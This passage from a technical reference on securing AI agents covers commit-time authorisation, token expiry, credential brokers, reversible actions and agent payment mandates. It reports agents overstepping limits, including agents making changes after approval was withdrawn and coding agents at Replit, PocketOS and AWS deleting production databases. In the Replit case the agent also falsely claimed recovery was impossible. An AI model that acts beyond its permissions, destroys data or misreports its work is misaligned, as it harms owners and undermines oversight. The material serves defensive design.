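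The proposed remedy, commit-time authorization, moves the decisive check to the moment the action takes effect. The service that makes the change must find at least one complete justification at that moment, which means:

- an approval that is still valid and covers exactly this action
- facts that still hold, such as the version of the record that the approver saw
- any earlier steps that the action depends on, completed
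- a match between the request and the approved target, operation and content
- a route to the action that nobody has cancelled

A single approval must meet every condition. Suppose a manager approves a change to version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket then changes to version 8, and the manager approves the change to that version too but later withdraws the second approval. A checker that tested each condition separately would find one approval that is still valid (the first) and one that names the current version (the second). It would let the change through, although no valid approval covers version 8.

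The service must also run the check and make the change in one indivisible step. In tests with separate approval and ticket services, checking both services again just before the write caught approvals that the owner had already withdrawn, but missed those withdrawn between the second check and the write. When one service holds the approval and another holds the data, the approval service can issue a reservation for one exact action, which the data service uses up as it makes the change. The reservation expires quickly, but until then it still works even if the owner withdraws the approval.

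Santos-Grueiro also measured whether agents without this protection notice when they lose permission. The table shows how many runs ended with the task finished and an unauthorised change made after an owner had withdrawn approval or altered something the approval depended on.

| Model | No signal | Agent receives a notice | Agent can look up the status |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
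| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable has fewer runs because its provider's safety filter refused some. The first column is a little unfair to the models, since their tools couldn't detect 22 of the 36 changes. Even among the 14 they could detect, GPT-5.6 Sol went ahead in 8 and Sonnet in 9. The stronger models almost always obeyed a notice, but most rarely looked for one. Telling an agent to check its own permissions is therefore a poor substitute for having the service check them.

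With the check in place, no unauthorised change went through, which follows from the design. The service also refused none of the legitimate changes in this test. In a separate programming test, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet lost permission to publish to the live system in 12 runs. Without the check, they published to it all 12 times. Their code passed its tests, so every run would have counted as a success in an evaluation of the code alone. With the check, they published to an approved staging system 11 times and stopped once. Their instructions had named staging as the fallback, so this is better evidence that agents can follow a permitted alternative than that they can find one.

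Compared with a simpler authorisation program, the check added less than a millisecond on average to a process that took about 50 milliseconds. Setting the reservation's lifetime is harder, because a very short one protects well only if legitimate software can finish in time. On cloud machines with a well-arranged client program, about 95% of actions on separate records finished within a 100-millisecond window. When 16 workers shared one client process on a desktop computer, almost none did.

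### Expiry as a race

A token's expiry helps only if it comes before the thief has finished, so it matters how quickly thieves start. CyberDesserts' *Compromised in 90 seconds* (2026) reports an experiment with decoy AWS keys placed on a server that looked like AI infrastructure. In six cases, somebody used a key 30 to 105 seconds after reading it. In a seventh case, it took 37 minutes. AWS usually takes 5 to 15 minutes to deliver the logs that would reveal this, and by then most of these thieves had been at work for several minutes.

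Seven cases over five days are a small sample, and a first use is often only a test of whether the key works. Not everyone who tests a key is a thief. When a contributor to the SANS Internet Storm Center posted AWS keys on GitHub, the tests began within minutes and came almost entirely from one company. Other exposed keys went untested for days. The fast cases are still the right ones to design for, because automated theft costs little to run.

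The next table shows how long such a thief can use a token that is stolen as soon as it is issued and cannot be renewed.

| Token lifetime | Thief starts after 30 seconds | After 105 seconds | After 37 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 4 min 30 s | 3 min 15 s | None |
| 1 hour | 59 min 30 s | 58 min 15 s | 23 min |
| 90 days | Nearly 90 days | Nearly 90 days | Nearly 90 days |

A thief usually steals a token partway through its life. Averaged over all possible moments of theft, the two faster thieves can use a five-minute token for about two minutes and one minute respectively, and a one-hour token for a little under half an hour each.

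A five-minute token can still last long enough for a theft like the 202-second export at Cloudflare. A thief who started 30 seconds after the token was issued could have finished the export, but one who started after 105 seconds would have run out of time seven seconds before the end. With the refund agent from the first section, which can pay out $100 every second, thieves who started at those times could take $19,500 to $27,000 with a five-minute token and about $350,000 with a one-hour token.

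Short-lived credentials hinder slower attacks more. One thief in the CyberDesserts experiment first used a key after 74 seconds and then spent about six minutes trying four AWS services. A five-minute token would have expired before the thief tried the last one, although a thief who expected short-lived tokens could go faster. Hackread's *Exposed AWS Credentials Lead to AI-Assisted Cloud Breach in 8 Minutes* covers a November 2025 attack that went from exposed test credentials to full control of a company's cloud environment. A five-minute credential would have expired before the attack finished, but the attacker could have continued if they had already used it to create another.

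cloudmagazin (2026) calls that case an outlier and points out that, according to the security firm Mandiant, intruders in 2025 spent a median of 14 days inside a network. That is a fair warning against assuming that every attack takes minutes. But the 14 days measure how long intruders go undiscovered, which strengthens the case for expiry. An organisation that waits to discover the intruder before cancelling a 90-day key may give the thief two weeks with it. A one-hour token would have expired 336 times over.

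Many leaked keys last far longer than 90 days because nobody cancels them. Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* reports that 88% of 10,616 leaked keys still worked when checked in August 2026. The median age of the working keys with a known creation date was five years. AWS had detected and restricted some of them, so a key that still works may give little access. GitGuardian, which like Truffle Security sells tools for finding leaked secrets, reports that 64% of the valid secrets it found in 2022 were still valid four years later. It says teams avoid replacing secrets for fear of breaking working systems.

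Replacing a permanent key with a one-hour token removes years of exposure and is worth doing almost everywhere. Cutting the token's life from one hour to five minutes removes at most another 55 minutes, which matters mainly for powerful credentials, and only if the thief cannot get the token renewed. Below five minutes, a cap on the number or value of actions will usually limit the damage more than a shorter life.

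### Tasks whose permissions nobody can list

The main objection to this approach is that Maria's refund is an easy example, and many people want agents for work whose steps they don't know in advance. If a manager asks an agent to find out why complaints have doubled and to fix the cause, it might need the support tickets, the delivery company's records, the source code, or something nobody has thought of. A broker that grants only what the request mentions will block the agent as soon as it needs anything else, but granting everything it might need brings back standing access.

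One reply is to let the agent ask for more access as it works. It starts with permission to read the complaints. If these point to late deliveries, it requests the delivery records for the last month, and the broker issues another short-lived token. Whoever approves access can then judge each request with more information than was available at the start, without having to foresee the whole task.

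A person or a program still has to make that judgement. A hijacked agent can make the same request that a legitimate agent would, so the decision should rest on facts the agent cannot alter, such as the user's original request and the sensitivity of the records. If a person decides, 200 tasks a day with three requests each would take 100 minutes at ten seconds a request, and ten seconds isn't long enough to think about an unusual one. It makes sense to grant harmless reading automatically and reserve human approval for actions that move money, publish something or change permissions.

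Agents also differ in how well they handle a refusal. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, 42 of the runs with a changed permission still had a legitimate way to finish, for example by reading the new version of a record and trying again. GPT-5.6 Sol found it in 30 of them, Sonnet in 16 and Qwen in 9. Tight permissions therefore leave some legitimate work unfinished, and how much depends on the model as well as on the permissions.

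The second reply is to split the work between agents. One agent reads complaints from strangers but cannot change anything. Another can change delivery settings but sees only a short structured report from the first, and a third can issue refunds. An attacker who hijacks the first agent has to get a harmful instruction through the report. The split makes this harder if the report contains only fixed fields and numbers, but helps little if it contains free text.

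Maiti assigned permitted destinations by duty. Research agents could reach GitHub and a project tracker, while operations agents could reach two messaging services. But the security audit agents could reach every machine in the fleet and the address where a Google Cloud machine can obtain its own credentials. Some duties require broad access, and dividing the work makes the agents that perform them more tempting targets. Maiti also mentions that exceptions were troublesome to manage when agents needed new destinations during development, which is a small-scale version of the open-ended task problem.

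Splitting the work also makes it harder to follow who authorised what. When one agent passes a task to another, a token can list the earlier agents inside its "act" field. But Jones and colleagues allow services to use only the user and the current agent when deciding on access, so the earlier agents are listed just for information. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard has no common rules for preserving and validating this chain of agents. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to describe agents that act for users. Both are drafts, so for now a company that connects agents from several vendors may have to set its own rules.

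These replies answer the objection well for an agent that mostly reads and seldom changes anything, because a broker can grant read access fairly freely and restrict everything else. They answer it poorly for an agent that repairs unfamiliar systems, where almost any action might be needed and a mistake does serious harm.

### The broker as a target

A broker collects the authority that the design takes away from the agents. Someone who controls it can request any token that any agent could have received, so short token lifetimes no longer help. Drift and Hugging Face's connector service were both brokers of a kind. Kenney and colleagues cite an earlier case, in which Hugging Face disclosed in June 2024 unauthorised access to secrets that users had stored for applications hosted on its platform.

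The trade can still be a good one, because a broker should be much easier to defend than an agent. It is ordinary software that does a few fixed things and never has to follow instructions in a stranger's email. Maiti's design also avoids a single central store by giving each agent its own companion program. An attacker who breaks into one companion gets only the keys it holds, which limits the damage unless the company has given every companion the same keys.

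The broker's permissions, like an agent's, should be designed as if its credentials were already stolen. If no agent works on payroll, the authorisation server can refuse to issue the broker payroll tokens. It can also cap how many refund tokens it issues to the broker each hour. The payment service should enforce its own limits, since it is the last system that can refuse a request from a compromised broker.

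A broker can also stop working. All the agents that depend on it then lose access within minutes, as their current tokens expire. Administrators may want an emergency key for outages. Because that key will be long-lived, powerful and seldom used, it needs an alarm that goes off on every use.

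## The database deleted at Replit and which actions can be undone

Narrow, short-lived credentials reduce how many harmful actions go through. A designer can also reduce the last factor in the worst-case formula, the share of the harm that cannot be undone. Three owners have described how coding agents deleted their live databases in 2025 and 2026. All three got their data back, but two needed the hosting company to find a copy they could not see themselves.

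### Nine days at Replit

Replit hosts software projects and offers an AI agent that builds them from plain-language requests. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the business-software community SaaStr, was using it to build an app for that community. After nine days, according to SaaStr, the agent got empty results from some database queries and ran commands that deleted the live database. The database held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

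Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything, and repeated it in eleven all-caps warnings. The freeze existed only in the conversation, and SaaStr says Replit's design offered no way to enforce one. Replit also used a single database for development and live data, which Lemkin had not realised. An agent building an app needs permission to delete tables while it experiments, but with only one database, that permission also let it delete real records, which it had no need to do.

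The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin reports that the rollback worked after all, in posts from 18 July that LatestLY reproduces. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide already described rollback as covering database changes. SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups.

The rollback relied on Neon, which hosted databases for Replit and kept a history of every change, typically for up to seven days. To rewind a database, Replit asked Neon for a branch, a copy of the database as it stood at a chosen moment. The agent had deleted the current data but not this history. Its false claim that the data could not be recovered was dangerous mainly because the history expires. If Lemkin had believed the claim and waited a week, the data might have been lost permanently.

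Within 72 hours, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that Replit would separate development databases from production ones. Replit now says its agent cannot modify the production database and reads its data from a read-only copy. When a user publishes an app, Replit flags database changes that could remove data and applies them only after the user approves.

Separating the databases doesn't fully protect live data. The agent still writes the app's code, and the published app has its own credential for the production database, so a faulty line could delete live data once the user publishes it. Owners can also undo the separation. In *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, a thread on Replit's forum, one user calls separate databases annoying, and a reply suggests pointing the live app at the development database, which would give the agent access to real records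 again.

### A token for domain names at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software for running car rental businesses. On 24 April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted its production database at the hosting company Railway. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, published the next day, PocketOS founder Jer Crane writes that the agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage where Railway keeps a database. It found a token in an unrelated file and sent one request, and the deletion took nine seconds.

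PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, which does not require the power to delete a volume. Crane says every Railway token had full authority. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says this token covered the whole account, but Railway also offered tokens limited to one workspace, or to one project and environment. Abdelwahab admits that Railway's process did not make the choice obvious.

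A narrower token might not have helped. The limits Abdelwahab lists for these tokens restrict where a token works but not which operations it permits. Custom domains usually belong to the live service, so even the narrowest token for managing them would have covered production and could presumably have deleted the volume. Crane therefore seems right to demand tokens limited by operation.

Railway stored a volume's backups in the volume itself and warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. The newest backup Crane could use was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that no longer had their bookings. Crane spent the day helping these companies rebuild their records from payment histories, calendars and emails.

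Crane announced on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data, in a post quoted by Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Abdelwahab explains that the deletion made backups look unavailable to the customer and that Railway keeps its own disaster backups at another site, but does not say which copy Railway used.

Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but its API, the interface that programs use, did not. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer had asked for help after deleting the wrong volume through the API. A Railway employee replied in the thread, antjanlaban's *Postgress volume lost* (2026), that such deletions were immediate and permanent. The thread records no recovery. Railway may have been unable to recover that volume, but Crane's very public complaint may also have made it search harder for PocketOS's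 data. A week after PocketOS lost its database, Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced the same 48-hour delay for the API.

### A clean-up that went too far

In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, Alexey Grigorev (alexeyondata) describes a deletion in February 2026 by an agent that had permission to run the commands it used. Grigorev was using Claude Code with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure according to a file listing what exists. The file was on an old computer, so Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure and started building duplicates. Grigorev told the agent to delete the duplicates, then gave it the old computer's Terraform archive for comparison. The agent unpacked the archive, which replaced the current file with one that included a live course platform. The agent then ran the command that destroys everything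 listed in the file, and Grigorev did not stop it.

The platform held two and a half years of students' work. The deletion request also covered the automatic backups. AWS support found a copy that Grigorev could not see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

| | SaaStr at Replit | PocketOS at Railway | Grigorev at AWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the work require the power to delete? | Yes, but only test data | No | Yes, but only duplicates |
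| Could the credential reach the backups? | Apparently not the host's history | Yes, those the customer could see | Yes, those the customer could see |
| How did the data come back? | Rollback by the customer | The host recovered it by the third day | The host recovered it after 24 hours |

These cases became well known partly because of how they ended, so they probably make recovery look more likely than it is. A customer should not count on a hidden copy that the host has not promised to keep or restore.

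### Five ways to make actions reversible

**Delayed deletion** hides an item immediately but erases it only after a waiting period. It protects against a stolen credential only if that credential cannot skip the wait. A PocketOS token could skip it, because Railway had built the delay into its dashboard and not into deletion itself. A thief could also log in to the database and delete every row without deleting the volume, which would not start the waiting period. The thief could also wait for the period to end. PocketOS lost its database on a Friday afternoon, so a 48-hour delay would have ended on Sunday afternoon.

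**Versioned storage** keeps the old copy of a file or record when someone overwrites or deletes it. Anyone who can delete old versions or change how long they are kept can defeat this protection. Replit keeps seven days of production history by default, and owners can extend this to 28 days on some plans, cut it to six hours or turn it off. If the owner replaces the database's credentials, as anyone should after a theft, they may no longer be able to view earlier history.

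A thief who can restore a database can use that permission to destroy recent work. A Replit owner can restore the production database to an earlier moment but cannot then move it forward again. Railway deletes all newer backups when somebody restores an older one.

**Backups under a different credential** survive the theft of the production credential. The backup system should fetch the data with read-only access, so that the production side holds no key to the backups. A thief then has to steal a second credential to reach them. The two credentials should be in separate secret stores, unlike the 136 keys at Hugging Face, which were stored together.

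Slow corruption is harder to protect against, because if somebody quietly alters records, the system keeps backing up the damage until the last good copy expires. Railway's *Backups* lists daily copies kept for 6 days, weekly copies kept for 27 days and monthly copies kept for 89 days. If the owner discovers the damage after ten days, every daily copy contains it, and the newest good weekly copy can be up to a week older than the damage.

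Grigorev now keeps backups outside Terraform. Every night, a program tests the latest backup by building a new database from it and running a simple query. This shows that the backup works, but counting rows would not reveal altered ones. Grigorev also turned on deletion protection, which prevents AWS from deleting the database until somebody switches the setting off. This guards against accidents, but a thief with the same access can switch it off.

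**Staged changes** let an agent prepare an action that somebody else commits. Replit's publishing step works this way for changes to the database's structure. Staging prevents harmful actions, so it also suits those that can't be undone. A thief can defeat it if the stolen credential can commit changes as well as propose them, or if another route skips the review, as Railway's API did. Staging also fails if the reviewer approves changes without reading them.

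**Compensating actions** reverse the effects of earlier ones. *Robust Agent Compensation* describes the usual pattern, called a saga, which breaks a long job into steps and gives each step an operation that reverses it. For example, if an agent books a flight and a hotel, then finds no rental car is available, it cancels the hotel and then the flight. This may not restore the exact starting point, because the airline might keep a fee.

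A thief will not run the cancellations, so a separate program needs to record the completed steps and be able to reverse them. That program's credential is also dangerous if stolen, because permission to cancel one agent's bookings may also allow cancelling everyone else's.

### Systems that let agents undo their work

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued in *GoEX* that people can judge the result of an action more easily than the code that will produce it. Their system runs the agent's action first, and the user then accepts the result or undoes it. When an action can't be undone, the system limits the damage through permissions, for example by letting the agent read email but not send it. Patil and colleagues also noted that whether a program can undo an action depends on its access. A program with full control of a database can restore it, but one that only uses Gmail might have to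 save its own copy of an email before deleting it.

Later systems differ in when they work out how to undo an action. According to *POLAR* (2026), SagaLLM writes the compensating steps when it plans the work, while STRATUS keeps a stack of completed actions that a separate undo agent can reverse. *POLAR* derives a recovery sequence before the action runs, so that whoever approves the action can inspect the sequence. However, it checks the sequence against the current state and does not fully simulate the state after the action.

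*Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that software can always cut an agent's context back to an earlier point, but can only partly reverse the agent's effects on the outside world. If the context is cut back to before the agent sent an email, the agent may send it again. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and environment together, and gives the agent information from the failed attempt.

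A program may be unable to determine whether there is anything to undo. If a hotel's booking service times out, the room may or may not be booked. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) explains that a local record of the request cannot make up for a missing record at the receiving service.

In published reports of real use, undo rarely works completely. Hapuarachchi (2026), in *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, examined 50 agent systems and found 128 reports of people relying on a recovery mechanism in real work. The run recovered fully in 19 cases, partly in 54 and not at all in 45, and the outcome was unclear in 10. Rollback achieved full recovery in 1 of 15 reports, and resuming from a saved checkpoint did so in 1 of 27. Logs did better, with full recovery in 7 of 25 reports and no outright failures, because people used them to find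 and repair the damage themselves.

These figures are not failure rates, because for 98 of the 128 reports the only evidence from users was GitHub issues, which people usually file when something breaks. Language models also did most of the classification, though Hapuarachchi checked every final label. The specific failures are still informative. A user of the coding agent Aider lost their own uncommitted work by undoing a bad edit. In Kilo Code, another tool, reverting a change undid the main agent's edits but not those of its sub-agents.

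Hapuarachchi found no coding agent that could compensate for effects on outside systems. Some research systems can, but the evidence comes from benchmarks, and Hapuarachchi found no reports of their guarantees holding in real use. A designer should not yet assume that an agent's own undo feature will make the worst case much less severe.

### When undo destroys other work

The longer a mistake goes unnoticed, the more work people build on it. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested ways to undo an agent's edit to a file that a colleague had since changed. Restoring the saved copy erased the colleague's work in all eight trials. A method that compared the versions removed only the agent's edit when the two changes were in different paragraphs. When the agent and the colleague had changed the same line, it left the file as it was for a person to resolve.

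Databases had the same problem. If someone had added a row to a table the agent created, deleting the table also deleted the row. PocketOS may have faced a larger version of this problem, since its customers were already working from the three-month-old backup when Railway recovered the newer data.

### Sorting actions by whether they can be undone

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration:

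- Somebody recorded the earlier state in full.
- Whoever is acting can write that state back without another person's help.
- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

They used these conditions to sort 536 tools that agents can call, from 20 servers, into five classes.

| Class | Meaning | Share of tools | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---:|---|
| R0 | No effect on outside systems | 62.1% | Act freely |
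| R1 | Fully restorable | 5.8% | Act, then notify |
| R2 | Reversible at a bounded, known cost | 3.4% | Ask, or use an approved budget |
| R3 | Hard to recover | 7.3% | Ask every time |
| R4 | Irreversible | 21.5% | Never act without approval |

Among the 203 tools that change something, 57% are in the irreversible class. These labels are drafts, and when Sufi reviewed 148 of them with AI assistance, the new rating matched the draft for only 75 and was more severe for 67. The shares are based on which tools are available and don't measure how often agents use each one.

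Requiring approval for actions at R2 or above would interrupt a lot of harmless work. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded attack-free runs and counted about 1.6 approval requests per run. Only 119 of the 770 runs that had originally succeeded would have finished without a request.

The next table sorts some common agent actions. The time limits for Railway and Replit come from those companies, and the other judgments are this reference's own.

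| Action | Can it be undone? | For how long? |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a file under version control | Yes, though later edits complicate it | As long as the history survives |
| Change rows in a Replit production database | Yes | 7 days by default |
| Delete a Railway volume | Yes | 48 hours |
| Book a hotel room | Partly, by cancelling | Until the hotel's deadline |
| Pay somebody | Sometimes, through a refund or chargeback | Depends on the payment method |
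| Give somebody access to a system | The permission can, but not what they did with it | Until they use it |
| Send an email | No, once it is delivered | Seconds, if the mail service delays sending |
| Publish customer data | No | Until somebody copies it |
| Ship goods or unlock a door | Only through physical work | Until the goods leave or somebody enters |

Disclosure cannot be undone because the owner does not control the copies other people make or what they remember. A disclosed password is a partial exception because the owner can cancel it, which is not possible with a customer's medical history. Patil and colleagues give deleting a Slack message as an example of undo, but this has the same limit because coworkers may already have read the message and acted on it. A correction may reduce the harm, but it does not remove the first message.

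Physical effects are hard to undo because there is no saved state to restore. Returning a wrongly shipped parcel takes a driver, fuel and the recipient's cooperation, and a destroyed sample can't be restored at all. For all these actions, protection has to come beforehand, by withholding the permission, capping how often the agent can use it, or having somebody else commit the action.

### Noticing in time

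A waiting period helps only if somebody notices the problem before the period ends. The share of damage that an owner can undo is roughly the share noticed in time multiplied by the share of restores that work. If the owner notices 90% of the damage in time and 80% of restores succeed (invented figures), 28% of the damage remains.

Large deletions are easy to notice, and Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. Quiet changes can go unseen for much longer. Mandiant reported that intruders spent a median of 14 days inside a network, which is longer than both Railway's 48 hours and Replit's default history of seven days. The length of the waiting period should therefore depend on how long subtle damage might take to find.

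When a customer deletes a volume in Railway's dashboard, Railway sends an email with a link to restore it. That email should go to an address the agent cannot access, because a hijacked agent could otherwise delete the message. Keeping old data for longer gives the owner more time to restore it, but every extra copy is another place where a thief can read the data.

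## Spending limits for agents that pay

A payment to a stranger can be harder to undo than a database deletion, but it is easier to limit in advance because a payment company can check the amount, the recipient and the running total before approving it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025 and now at version 0.2 (April 2026), builds such limits into online shopping. The FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry group known for login standards, is using AP2 and a similar Mastercard proposal as starting points for common standards.

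AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection and that "all LLMs and Agents MUST be considered potential attackers". The protocol therefore relies on signed records called mandates, which the other parties to a purchase check with ordinary software.

### A purchase with the user present

One of AP2's examples is a $150 pet rabbit. With the user present, the purchase goes roughly like this:

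1. The shopping agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs a checkout that lists the rabbit and its price.
2. The agent asks a credential provider, such as a digital wallet, for the available payment methods and picks one.
3. The agent drafts two mandates. The Checkout Mandate covers what the user is buying, and the Payment Mandate gives the merchant, the amount and the card. Both contain a hash of the signed checkout, which ties them to this order.
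4. A "trusted surface", a screen that must not involve a language model, shows the user what the mandates contain. The user approves, for example with a fingerprint, and the screen's software signs both.
5. The credential provider checks the Payment Mandate and issues a payment token.
6. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the merchant, which compares the mandate with the cart. The merchant's payment processor checks that the token is for this order.

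The signing key belongs to the user or to the company that provides the agent. If it belongs to the company, the company must keep the agent from using it without the trusted surface.

The user approves an exact price at a named shop, so a thief who copies the Payment Mandate cannot use it for another order. A hijacked agent can still influence which product the user sees.

### A purchase while the user is away

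A user who plans to be away signs "open" mandates, which set limits on a purchase instead of approving a final order. In another AP2 example, an agent may buy one pair of gold trainers in one size from one shop, for up to $200, within an hour. The open mandates also contain the agent's public key. When the agent finds the shoes for $199, it writes "closed" mandates for that order and signs them with its private key. The merchant and the credential provider check the closed mandates against the user's limits. If either cannot confirm that the purchase fits, it can refuse and ask for the user to return.

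A thief therefore needs the agent's private key as well as the open mandates. AP2's *Payment Mandate* and the main documentation define these limits:

| Limit | What the user can set | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Price | A maximum and minimum for each payment | Credential provider and card network |
| Budget | A total across repeated payments | Credential provider and card network |
| Repetition | An interval, from daily to yearly or on demand, and a maximum number | Credential provider and card network |
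| Merchant | A list of permitted shops | Merchant, credential provider and card network |
| Items | Acceptable products and quantities | Merchant |
| Payment method | A list of permitted cards or accounts | Credential provider and card network |
| Time | The first and last payment dates, and when the mandate expires | Credential provider and card network; the merchant also checks expiry |

None of these restricts the delivery address, so a thief with the agent's key might have the permitted shoes sent elsewhere unless the merchant prevents it. AP2 also has no daily spending cap and no waiting period for new merchants, though developers can define extra limits. Its units are also easy to confuse, because AP2 defines the price limit in cents but one of its examples gives a maximum of 100.50. Software that mistook cents for dollars would set the limit a hundred times too high.

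Reuse of an open mandate is a more serious weakness. A user who authorises one pair of shoes probably does not want five. AP2 makes the shopping agent responsible for not signing several orders under the same mandate. Credential providers, networks and processors "MAY" reject the extra orders but don't have to. AP2 suggests having ordinary code check each order before signing it with the agent's key. That protects against a hijacked model but not a stolen key, because the thief can sign without running that code.

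If the designer assumes the key is stolen, the companies handling the payment must themselves refuse an unauthorized second order. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of AP2, makes this a security requirement. An open mandate may cover several purchases only if its repetition and budget limits allow them and the running total stays within those limits.

### Card networks and other payment schemes

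The card networks issue agent-specific tokens that stand in for the card number. Visa requires companies that provide agents to register, and it checks the agent's signature when the agent collects payment credentials. The user has a passkey tied to a device and approves each purchase instruction. According to PYMNTS's *Visa Gives AI Shopping Agents ‘Intelligent Commerce’ Superpowers*, users can preset dollar limits, merchant categories or approval prompts.

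Visa Acceptance Solutions' *Intelligent Commerce* gives sample requests, such as one for black running shoes with a $150 purchase limit. A limit written in a prompt, like this one, protects against theft only if the payment network also enforces it.

Mastercard says its Agentic Tokens keep every agent payment, including recurring ones, within limits the user defines. The company also has a signed record called Verifiable Intent, which resembles AP2's mandates. According to the project's description, mirrored on Ecosyste.ms, software verifies the amount, payee and merchant at the time of purchase, while brand, colour and size only provide context. If the shop's product codes don't distinguish sizes, an order for the wrong size could pass every check.

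Dakota, a payments company, offers agent mandates in beta. Unlike AP2, these mandates can limit spending per calendar period, but Dakota warns customers not to confuse a budget for each recipient with a total. If each of three recipients can receive 10,000 a month, the agent can spend 30,000 a month. Adding a fourth recipient raises this to 40,000 without anyone changing an amount. Dakota therefore requires a combined ceiling on the amount or number of payments before a customer can add a recipient. Replacing a recipient counts as adding one, because the new recipient starts with an unused budget.

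### A stolen payment credential over a weekend

Suppose a company's agent buys office supplies, and somebody steals its payment credential at 6 p.m. on a Friday. The company cancels the credential at 6 p.m. on Monday, 72 hours later. The payment service accepts one payment every ten seconds, and the account holds enough money for all of them. (These figures are invented.)

If the only limit is $100 per purchase, the thief can make 25,920 payments and take $2,592,000 without any single payment looking large. A $10 cap would still allow a loss of $259,200. To keep the loss to $2,000 with this limit alone, the company would have to set the cap at about 8 cents.

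The table adds one limit at a time. It assumes that the company's two usual suppliers deliver only to its office and take returns for a 15% fee.

| Limits in force | Payments possible | Worst-case loss |
|---|---:|---:|
| $100 per purchase | 25,920 | $2,592,000 |
| Also $500 a day | 20 at $100 each | $2,000 |
| Also three purchases a day | 12 | $1,200 |
| Also a fixed list of the two suppliers | 12 | $180 |
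| The same list, but the stolen credential can add recipients | 12 | $1,200 |
| New recipients must wait 24 hours | 12 | $945 |
| New recipients must wait four days | 12 | $180 |

The daily total allows $2,000 in 72 hours because the theft spans four calendar days. The thief can take $500 just before midnight and another $500 just after. A rolling 24-hour limit would have kept the loss to $1,500. Dakota uses calendar periods because February has fewer than 30 days, so a rolling 30-day limit would wrongly refuse some payments due on the 15th of every month.

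With a limit of three purchases a day at up to $100 each, the thief can spend at most $300 a day, so the $500 daily limit has no effect. It would matter if someone raised the per-purchase cap to $200, because three purchases could then total $600.

If the list of recipients is fixed, the thief can only order supplies that the company didn't want. Returning them costs $180 and takes some staff time. If the stolen credential can change the list, the thief can add their own account and send money to it.

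A 24-hour wait lets the thief start paying that account on Saturday evening. Nine payments over three calendar days come to $900, and three unwanted orders on Friday add $45 in return fees. A four-day wait lasts longer than the theft, but it also delays the first payment to every honest new supplier. A manager could approve urgent payments with a different credential.

Slow theft remains a problem, since a thief who took $300 a day for a month before anybody noticed would have $9,000. If the company had issued the credential to buy $400 worth of chairs, a $400 budget for that task would have limited the loss to that amount, however long the theft lasted.

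### Why the budget belongs to the task

Like the refund cap in the first section, that budget works only if the payment system keeps one running total for the task. Otherwise, each new token would allow another $400 in spending.

Agents also ask for new tokens when no attacker is involved. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who confirms one $500 transfer. The issuer creates a single-use token and the transfer succeeds, but the acknowledgement gets lost. The agent tries again, the issuer creates a new token, and another $500 leaves the account, even though each token was used only once.

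Xu and colleagues tested how often agents repeat a high-risk action when they can't tell whether the first attempt worked. They gave models from three families 282 such actions, created four kinds of uncertainty about the outcome, and ran every combination three times, for 10,152 runs. The agents requested an equivalent action again in 39.8% of runs. The rate was 58% after a lost acknowledgement, 46% after a timeout, 31% after an ambiguous result, and 24% after a delegation or restart. Agents probably repeat actions much less often in ordinary work, because every run in the test had an uncertain outcome. But timeouts are common on real networks, and an agent that repeats a payment after even a small share of them could be expensive.

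Their remedy, CapLease, works as follows:

1. When the user confirms an action, CapLease stores a lasting record of the exact action, the confirmation and the number of times the agent may carry it out.
2. If the agent asks again under the same confirmation, CapLease returns the existing record with no new allowance.
3. Just before the payment, it reserves one use in a single indivisible step, so two copies of the agent cannot both claim it.
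4. The payment request carries a fixed reference number. A retry carries the same number, so the payment service can recognise it and return the first result.
5. When the receipt arrives, CapLease marks the use as spent.

Xu and colleagues compared CapLease with other controls in 282 matched workflows. Three permission systems, Progent, PACT and AIRGuard, allowed the repeated action every time the agent got a fresh token. SUDP, which ties each use of a secret to an approved operation, stopped reuse of the same grant but also allowed the repeated action with every fresh token. CapLease allowed no repeats, and neither did an ordinary server database that kept the same records, so the protection comes from the lasting record rather than a new kind of token. CapLease added 0.92 milliseconds on average.

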